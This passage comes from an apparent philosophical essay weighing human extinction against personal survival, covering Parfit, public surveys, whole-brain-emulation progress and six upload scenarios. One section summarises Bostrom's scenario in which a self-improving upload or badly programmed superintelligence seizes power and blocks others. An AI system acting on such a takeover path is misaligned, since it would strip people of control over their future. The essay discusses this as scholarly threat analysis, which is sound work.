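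Another part of the same paper complicates the verdict. Parfit thinks that when two outcomes contain the same total benefit, it is in one way better if fewer people share it. He would rather Tom lived to eighty than Tom and Dick each lived to forty. If eight billion people each lived for a thousand years, they would have eight trillion years of life between them. If the population stayed at eight billion but everyone lived to eighty, those thousand years would contain the same total, divided among a hundred billion people.

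By Parfit's own principle, a millennium in which people lived long lives and had no children would be in one way better than an ordinary one, and all of the loss would come afterwards. If an asteroid were certain to destroy the Earth in a thousand years, his reasoning would count in favour of the long lives.

Parfit does not always prefer the larger total. He gives weight both to total well-being and to how much each person gets, and says that the second matters more. He prefers a million people at a well-being level of 1,000 to a hundred billion people at level 1, although the larger group has a hundred times as much well-being. Longer lives could also give each person more, since a thousand years is 12.5 times as long as eighty. His verdict on human extinction is therefore most secure if our successors would have had wonderful lives, and perhaps long ones, as he expected.

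Someone could agree that humanity's end would be worse and still deny that choosing it would be wrong. Parfit himself finds it fairly plausible that we should sometimes give smaller benefits to living people rather than larger ones to future people, much as parents may save their own child before several strangers. He warns that if every generation did this, they might together wreck the Earth.

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous and painless extinction would wrong our forebears. Many of them gave their lives or livelihoods for posterity, and ending humanity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. This argument identifies a victim for those who think an act can be wrong only if it wrongs someone. But it is hard to believe that the dead are the main reason to keep humanity going. The same choice would have mattered at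 least as much if the first human beings had faced it, with no ancestors who had sacrificed anything for them.

### What people say when asked

Parfit's guess about most people turned out to be right. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of his comparison on members of the public. They replaced his 99 per cent with 80 per cent to make recovery seem more plausible, and did not specify the kind of catastrophe. Participants first ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, 80 per cent killed and 100 per cent killed. Those who put no catastrophe first and total extinction last then said which difference in badness was greater. The researchers counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent.

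Schubert and colleagues randomly gave other participants different versions of the comparison. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, humanity would reach a future without war, crime or depression unless everyone died.

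| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People working to reduce existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People killed | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras killed | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People sterilised | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 British people, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The percentages include only those who gave the expected ranking.

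The sterilisation version is the most useful here because humanity still dies out but nobody is killed. In Britain, the share who found extinction uniquely bad doubled. In the United States it rose by ten percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.059). More people seem to see the end of humanity as bad in itself when there is no killing, but they were not a majority in either country.

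Even this version does not fully separate the end of humanity from other harms. Sterilising people against their will harms them, and if nobody can have children, the last generation will grow old with no younger people to look after it. A respondent might have been thinking of that generation's lonely old age rather than the world without people that followed. Parfit's thousand-year case would be a cleaner test, since everyone in it benefits and consents.

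The low figures in the first row also do not show that people see no further loss. Suppose that somebody measures badness in deaths and adds an amount *L* for the end of humanity, expressed as a percentage of the world's population. The step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent then costs 80, and the step from 80 to 100 per cent costs 20 + *L*. The second is greater only if

20 + *L* > 80,

which means that *L* has to be more than 60. With eight billion people alive, someone could think the end of humanity as bad as 4.7 billion deaths, over and above the deaths it involved, and still not count as finding it uniquely bad. The experiment measures whether people think the further loss is enormous, and most people without a prompt do not.

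It also leaves out some of the people who disagree most. In the British group that read about people being killed, 44 of 257 participants gave some other ranking, and the researchers did not ask them the second question. Anyone who thought it better for everybody to die than for 80 per cent to would have been among those 44. In a separate survey of 183 Americans by Schubert and colleagues, 22 per cent did not call human extinction bad.

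Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and neglect the long term. In support of this, the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad jumped after a one-paragraph reminder about the long term. But the reminder directed participants' attention, and an equally vivid paragraph about the victims might have pushed the answers the other way. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. That is mild evidence that the view survives reflection, though reflective people can share a mistake.

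The effect of the utopian future fits Clifton's objection, since people cared much more about losing the future when they knew it would be good. However, participants in that version were also told that if everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever, so they may have cared about that loss as well as the loss of future happiness.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether human extinction within the next hundred years would be good or bad, and why. It surveyed 185 Americans in 2022, 143 people in China in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024. In each group, 66 to 70 per cent said extinction would be bad, 21 to 27 per cent said it would be neither good nor bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good.

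The American participants most strongly endorsed three reasons, which were the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who died. Of these, only the pain is clearly part of the process of going extinct. Participants thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary people holding a pure equivalence view, unless the participants were counting the early deaths that a painless extinction can still involve.

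The same people did not treat the loss as overwhelming. When Coleman and colleagues asked the 2024 group to rank eight social problems, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another experiment, they first asked participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Participants who had answered this then gave a lower threshold for human extinction, with the median falling from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. But when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and addressing other problems, they gave extinction no more priority than before.

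### How far such answers can be trusted

These results show that people other than utilitarians and those who study existential risk also regret the end of humanity, and that this regret does not depend entirely on pain. Most people also give great weight to the deaths of those alive, so anyone who holds that eight billion deaths hardly count has to explain why nearly everyone is mistaken.

The survey answers are much weaker evidence about how large the further loss is, because people have little feeling for large numbers. Torres observes that the difference between three and four murders feels much greater than the difference between 1,984,723 and 1,984,724 deaths in a war, although each is a single death. This numbness would make people underrate both the deaths of eight billion people and the loss of trillions of future lives. Correcting for it would raise both sides of Parfit's comparison,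 but we cannot tell from the surveys by how much.

The surveys of extinction also did not ask what people would think if somebody took our place. Coleman and colleagues told the 2024 group that extinction meant that "no human being will ever live anymore". Whether people would apply that description to a world of uploads depends on whether they think a human being needs a body. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the first nationally representative survey on that subject, but people's opinions about sentient machines do not show whether they think such machines could make up for our absence. Torres has tried to ask philosophers about replacement, in a survey announced in Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*. The questions in the announcement include what they would say if a new species of humans replaced us,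 or if our extinction were entirely voluntary.

The reasons people gave Coleman and colleagues suggest that successors would affect how they judge the end of humanity. Uploads who kept our science would preserve human progress, and if they had descendants, there would still be future generations to protect. People who gave those reasons might regret little about a world of uploads that came about without killing anyone. Or they might realise that they had cared about human bodies all along. Researchers could find out by adding a sentence to the sterilisation version saying that conscious uploads would live on after the last human died.

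## Cases in which the two answers differ

If an asteroid killed everyone tomorrow, neither individuals nor humanity would survive, so it would hardly matter which kind of survival someone cared about. Uploading could lead to futures in which it matters a great deal. Six such futures test four views: the impersonal view, the person-affecting view, Finneron-Burns's view that humanity requires human bodies, and Adams's view that humanity is a shared project with a history. Each case starts with eight billion people alive, and the uploads are conscious in all but the case about unconscious emulations.

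### Successors take everyone's place

In one case, everyone undergoes a destructive scan that kills them, and eight billion new people wake up with their memories. The human species also ends, but culture and intelligent life continue, as does the line of descent if copying a brain is a kind of descent.

On the impersonal view, this is a mass killing but not an existential catastrophe. On the person-affecting view, it is about the worst thing that could happen, because everybody loses the rest of their life and nobody who existed gains anything. Finneron-Burns would say that humanity has ended, but on Adams's view humanity continues as long as the uploads take over our institutions and unfinished work.

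Bostrom gives some reasons for preventing existential catastrophes that do not depend on the size of the future, and two of them also apply to the deadly scanner. One is that if a small genocide is wrong, and a large one is no less wrong, then killing everybody is presumably wrong too. This argument is about victims, and the scanner kills as many people as an asteroid would. The other appeals to democracy, since most people would probably favour preventing existential catastrophes if they thought about it carefully. Most would probably also vote against the scanner if they knew that it killed people.

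He also mentions a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, but this gives no reason to stop the scanner, since the uploads could receive the inheritance.

### Uploading arrives too late

Suppose instead that uploading works, but only after everyone now alive has died, mostly of old age. The likelihood of this depends on how far off emulation is, and the evidence on that has grown quickly in the past two years.

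The most complete brain maps are still of insects. In September 2026, researchers published a wiring diagram of a male fruit fly that Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map to date. The map contains 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* says it covers the central brain, the optic lobes and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

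A month later, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, described running a female fly's wiring diagram as a network of 172,433 cells in a simulated body. They did not train the network, and took its parameters from an earlier published model. The simulated fly found its way around obstacles to 95 per cent of the odour sources in nine arenas. When they shuffled the connections but kept the number each neuron had, the fly reached only 18 per cent. They also weakened certain synapses while the fly foraged, which taught it to avoid a smell it had previously approached.

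This is impressive for an untrained network, but the wiring diagram leaves a lot out. A smell set off 68 per cent of the cells that encode odours, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly, until Minnick and colleagues cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent of the original. The command for an escape jump never reached the motor neuron that carries it out, because the diagram lacks an electrical junction that the command depends on in a living fly. A fixed rule also turned the activity of the leg neurons into steps. An upload of Ruth would need to keep what she learned while she was alive, but the experiment does not show that a wiring diagram preserves such learning, because the simulated fly learned to avoid the smell during the simulation.

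The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that a Stanford team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, collected over five years. This is the most prominent new project on the human brain, but it is not an attempt at emulation. Functional MRI, one of the methods the team will use, tracks blood flow and, as Zanichelli and colleagues note, cannot pick out single neurons. The resulting model could be very useful to neuroscientists, but it would be more like the language model trained on a diary than an upload of a person.

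*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the materials Zanichelli's group published, suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The main obstacle is a shortage of good data rather than of computing power. Nobody has yet recorded a whole brain's activity cell by cell, even in a worm. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's and 30 million times the volume.

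Cost is another obstacle. The first complete wiring diagram of a worm cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $100 per neuron, a map of one person's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Even if the price falls to about $1 by 2030, as the summary projects, the map would cost $86 billion. So the first human upload might be of little use to most people alive at the time.

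The price could fall much further if AI took over more of the work. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping a mouse brain: $200 to $300 million for the imaging, and another $7 to $21 billion for people to check that software had traced the neurons correctly. Funding has been unreliable, though. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports that the US government has cancelled two grants that provided over $4 million for mapping more of the mouse brain.

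Estimates of when human emulation will arrive vary widely. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes it as "likely a few decades away". Many neuroscientists expect it to take longer. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists conducted between August and October 2024, of whom 33 were experts on how brains physically store memories and 279 had presented at a computational and systems neuroscience conference. The median respondent thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a human emulation by 2075, 50 per cent by 2125 and 90 per cent by 2200. Only 12 per cent of the memory experts invited and 7 per cent of the conference group replied. The respondents were also guessing about a technology that few of them work on, and AI has since become much better at scientific research.

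If the survey's median dates are right, most people alive today will die before anyone can upload. The average person has about 40 years left, which is until 2066. A baby born this year would be 49 in 2075 and 99 in 2125. If the Allen Institute is right, many young people could live to see the first human emulation, though they might not be able to afford one themselves.

Some people hope to have their brains preserved until uploading is possible. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents to imagine an animal's brain that scientists had fixed with chemicals and stored at very low temperature, without error. The median estimate was a 40 per cent chance that an emulation showing the animal's long-term memories in its behaviour could in theory be made from the brain's structure. This rose to 62 per cent if scientists had also recorded from the animal's brain cells beforehand. The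 median estimate that at least some memories could be read from such a brain was 41 per cent, but answers tended to fall near either 10 or 75 per cent.

There is good evidence that long-term memories do not need constant brain activity. In some operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the review *Structural brain preservation* notes that this has no major effect on their long-term memory or personality. If Ruth were preserved, she would probably lose only her last few thoughts.

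Even after perfect preservation, her chance of living again would be at most about 40 per cent multiplied by *s*, the probability that an upload of her would be her. If *s* is one half, the limit is about 20 per cent, and somebody would also have to want to revive her. That could still be a good bet for someone who is dying anyway, if she can pay for it.

If nobody now alive lives to be uploaded, humanity continues through ordinary births, and the species, the line of descent and the culture all last at least until some later generation uploads. On the impersonal view, almost nothing is lost. Adams would not object, and Finneron-Burns would not until the last human body died. We have missed something only on the person-affecting view, and only if people can survive uploading rather than merely being succeeded by their uploads. In that case, each of us might have had another 1,400 years. Bostrom's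 2002 remark about a posthuman world that arrives too late for us rests on the same thought.

### Nobody makes any new minds

Suppose that everyone survives as an upload, lives very well, and never creates anyone else. This resembles Parfit's story about people who live for a thousand years without children, except that the uploads need not die. On the person-affecting view, it is hard to imagine a better future.

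If no new people are added, intelligent life and culture survive only as long as the existing people do. If uploads died at the rate behind Bostrom's life expectancy figure of 1,400 years, a population of eight billion would shrink to one in about 32,000 years, and humanity in every sense would end when that person died. Reliable backups could prevent this.

This civilisation may well have reached technological maturity, because Bostrom requires only that the most advanced technologies be available, not that anyone use them. It is therefore neither extinct nor stagnant. On the impersonal view, however, it may still be what he calls an "unconsummated realisation", a kind of flawed realisation in which humanity has mature technology but fails to put it to good use.

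Divided equally among the eight billion people, Bostrom's larger estimate of 10⁵⁴ years of life gives each person 1.25 × 10⁴⁴ years. To fit those into the five billion years that an average star lasts, each person would have to think 2.5 × 10³⁴ times as fast as a human being. No computer could work that fast, because a thought that now takes a tenth of a second would have to take 4 × 10⁻³⁶ seconds, in which light travels less than a trillionth of the width of a proton.

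Even if the uploads ran a million times faster than we do, which is an ambitious assumption, they would live through 4 × 10²⁵ years between them. That is a tiny fraction of the total, so anyone who measures the future's value by adding up years of life should conclude that almost all of it has been lost, even though nobody has died.

The uploads might do better than this. Bostrom suggests that saving energy until the universe is older and colder may be most efficient, so they could live long after the stars had burned out. They might also grow into much larger minds whose years were worth more than ours. The arithmetic is less damaging on Parfit's view that it is better in one way if fewer people share the same total benefit. Adams would see a project in which people still pursued science and the arts but no longer hoped for grandchildren. Finneron-Burns would still say that humanity had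 ended, even though all its members were alive and content.

### The uploads have no experiences

Suppose the emulations work, argue and tell jokes just as people do, but none of them is conscious. Ruth has not survived in any way worth having, because she will never experience anything again, even if an unconscious machine with her memories still counts as her. Humanity has not survived either, as most people understand survival, because the species is extinct and nobody is left to enjoy or understand the culture that the emulations keep producing.

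Yet in Bostrom's 2013 scheme this is not human extinction, because his definition of humanity requires intelligence but not consciousness. If the emulations reach technological maturity, the outcome is an unconsummated realisation, as in his example of unconscious machines replacing biological minds.

Both kinds of survival can fail even though the scheme would class the outcome as flawed realisation. If the emulations never reached maturity, the outcome would be classed as permanent stagnation, and humanity would still count as surviving. If a disaster destroyed them after a thousand years, humanity would count as going extinct at that point, even though no one had felt anything during those thousand years.

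Bostrom still takes such a future seriously, because he regards all four classes of existential catastrophe as comparably serious. But the classification can mislead. Someone who tracked only the risk of extinction would count a world of unconscious emulations as a success. And calling a future flawed requires a judgement about value, so someone who valued knowledge even if nobody was aware of it could deny that any catastrophe had occurred. Greaves avoids both problems by including sentience in her preferred definition of extinction.

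A future also counts as a flawed realisation only if nobody can feasibly put it right, and this one might be reversible. The emulation of Ruth would contain her memories, much as a preserved brain does. If engineers later found a way to run it with consciousness, the resulting person might be Ruth, on the psychological view of identity. But the emulations would all say that they were already conscious, so the only people with much reason to investigate might be biological humans who had refused to upload.

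Forecasts of when emulation will arrive do not help determine whether an emulation would be conscious. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey defined an emulation by its causal structure and behaviour, so a machine could fulfil the survey's prediction for 2125 and still have no experiences. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report.

### One upload takes power

In a scenario Bostrom described in 2002, uploads arrive before human-level AI, and one upload becomes too powerful for anyone to resist. Engineers could improve an upload more easily than a brain, by running it faster, giving it more computing power or tidying up its design. The improved upload might then find better ways to improve itself. If this happened suddenly, the upload could invent technologies that gave it enormous power, and could stop anyone else from uploading.

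The order of events Bostrom supposed now looks unlikely, since human emulation still seems to be decades away. But he also thought that a badly programmed superintelligence, or a small group that controlled one, could bring about much the same result. Some people hope instead that uploads will arrive early enough to provide trusted human judgement during the development of superintelligence. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines whether that is realistic. Both this hope and Bostrom's fear depend on an upload's potential to think much faster than we do.

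If the ruling upload prevents other people from uploading but otherwise leaves them alone, they live out ordinary lives and have children, and humanity survives in every sense. Bostrom's verdict that this is an existential disaster therefore rests only on the value such a world would lack. Finneron-Burns could say that humanity had survived, as long as people were flourishing. Adams would worry that a project once shared by everyone now depended on what one mind would permit.

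On the person-affecting view, the verdict on the ban depends on whether people survive uploading. If they do, the ban deprives the average person of some 1,360 expected years of life, and the upload that imposed it has done something close to mass killing. If they don't, the ban has saved people from a machine that would have killed them. An animalist, who thinks people don't survive uploading, could therefore welcome the ban while loathing the ruler, and would also deny that the ruler is the person whose name it uses.

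### People change until little of them is left

In the last case, everyone survives uploading and then keeps changing. After ten thousand years, the upload that was once Ruth remembers nothing of her town or her family and cares about things she could not have understood.

On the usual psychological theory, the mind that now exists is still Ruth, but it has very few direct psychological links to the woman who entered the scanner. If Parfit is right that concern should weaken as such links do, she may have little reason to care about that mind.

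A made-up rate of change shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that half of Ruth's remaining links to her present self disappear every fifty years. After a thousand years, only about a millionth are left. If she cares about each future year in proportion to the links that remain, then *T* more years are worth as much to her as

72 × (1 − 2^(−*T*/50))

years lived just as she is now. Forty years of biological life are worth about 31 such years, and 1,400 years as an upload are worth about 72. A billion years are also worth about 72. If she treats 40 and 1,400 years as fixed lengths of life, she should now accept a destructive scan only if the upload has at least a 43 per cent chance of being her, whereas earlier she needed 2.9 per cent. Shulman's argument that existing people have a huge stake in the distant future becomes much weaker too.

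The rate is arbitrary, and uploads could slow the loss by keeping better records of their lives than we do. People who believe in a further fact would reject the whole calculation. They would say that if that fact still holds in ten thousand years, the pain and pleasure felt then will be fully Ruth's, however little she has in common with her earlier self.

A person who changes this much is rather like a family line. Each stage of her life shapes the next and passes on some of its traits, and the latest stage may be no closer to the original Ruth than a remote descendant would be. If continuity is what matters, the difference between a person surviving and her line of descent surviving shrinks as lives get longer.

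Humanity may change just as much, and whether that is bad depends on the direction of the change. Bostrom would welcome some such changes, but he also describes a "whimper", a future in which a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything we value. He thinks evolution could cause this. In a race to colonise space, for example, selection would favour those who spent all their resources on sending out more colonists. Uploads can copy themselves, so those that gave up music to make more copies might eventually outnumber the music lovers. Such a process could be hard to stop once it had begun. On the impersonal view, such a loss would be an existential catastrophe, whereas changes that led to better lives would be welcome. Adams can accept very large changes if each stage grows out of the one before.

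### Where the views divide

The four views agree most about the unconscious emulations, which hardly anyone would accept as a substitute for people. They also mostly agree about uploading that arrives late, since only the person-affecting view gives us a reason to regret the delay.

The two answers differ most about replacing everyone and about keeping everyone but never creating new minds. On the impersonal view, replacing everyone loses almost none of the future's value, while never creating new minds may lose nearly all of it. On the person-affecting view, replacing everyone is about the worst possible future, and keeping everyone without creating anyone new is about the best. Finneron-Burns judges both futures the same way because neither contains any human bodies.

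Some of the disagreement is about identity rather than value. Two people who both care only about those now alive could disagree about the ruling upload's ban if one thinks uploading saves people and the other thinks it kills them.

| Case | What happens to people now alive | What happens to humanity | Impersonal view | Person-affecting view | Humanity needs human bodies | Humanity is a shared project |
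|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successors take everyone's place | All die in the scanner | The species ends; culture, intelligent life and perhaps descent continue | Mass killing, but no existential catastrophe | About the worst outcome | Humanity has ended | Continues if the uploads inherit enough |
| Uploading arrives too late | All die, mostly of old age, unless brain preservation saves some | Continues in every sense until a later generation uploads | Almost nothing lost | A great benefit missed, if people survive uploading | Continues until the last body dies | Continues |
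| Nobody makes any new minds | All survive | The species ends; culture and intelligent life last as long as the people do | Possibly an existential catastrophe | About the best outcome | Humanity has ended | Continues in part |
| The uploads have no experiences | None survives in a way worth having | Only unconscious intelligence continues | Existential catastrophe | Everyone has died for nothing | Humanity has ended | Loses its point |
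| One upload takes power | At most one survives as an upload; the rest live ordinary lives | Continues in every sense, if the upload leaves people alone | Existential catastrophe if little of the possible value remains | A great loss if people survive uploading, a rescue if they do not | Continues if people flourish | Continues only as far as the upload allows |
| People change until little of them is left | All survive at first; later they may be the same people with few links to their past | The species ends; intelligent life continues, but our culture may not | Depends on what they become | Good, though distant years may count for little | Humanity has ended | Continues if each stage builds on the last |
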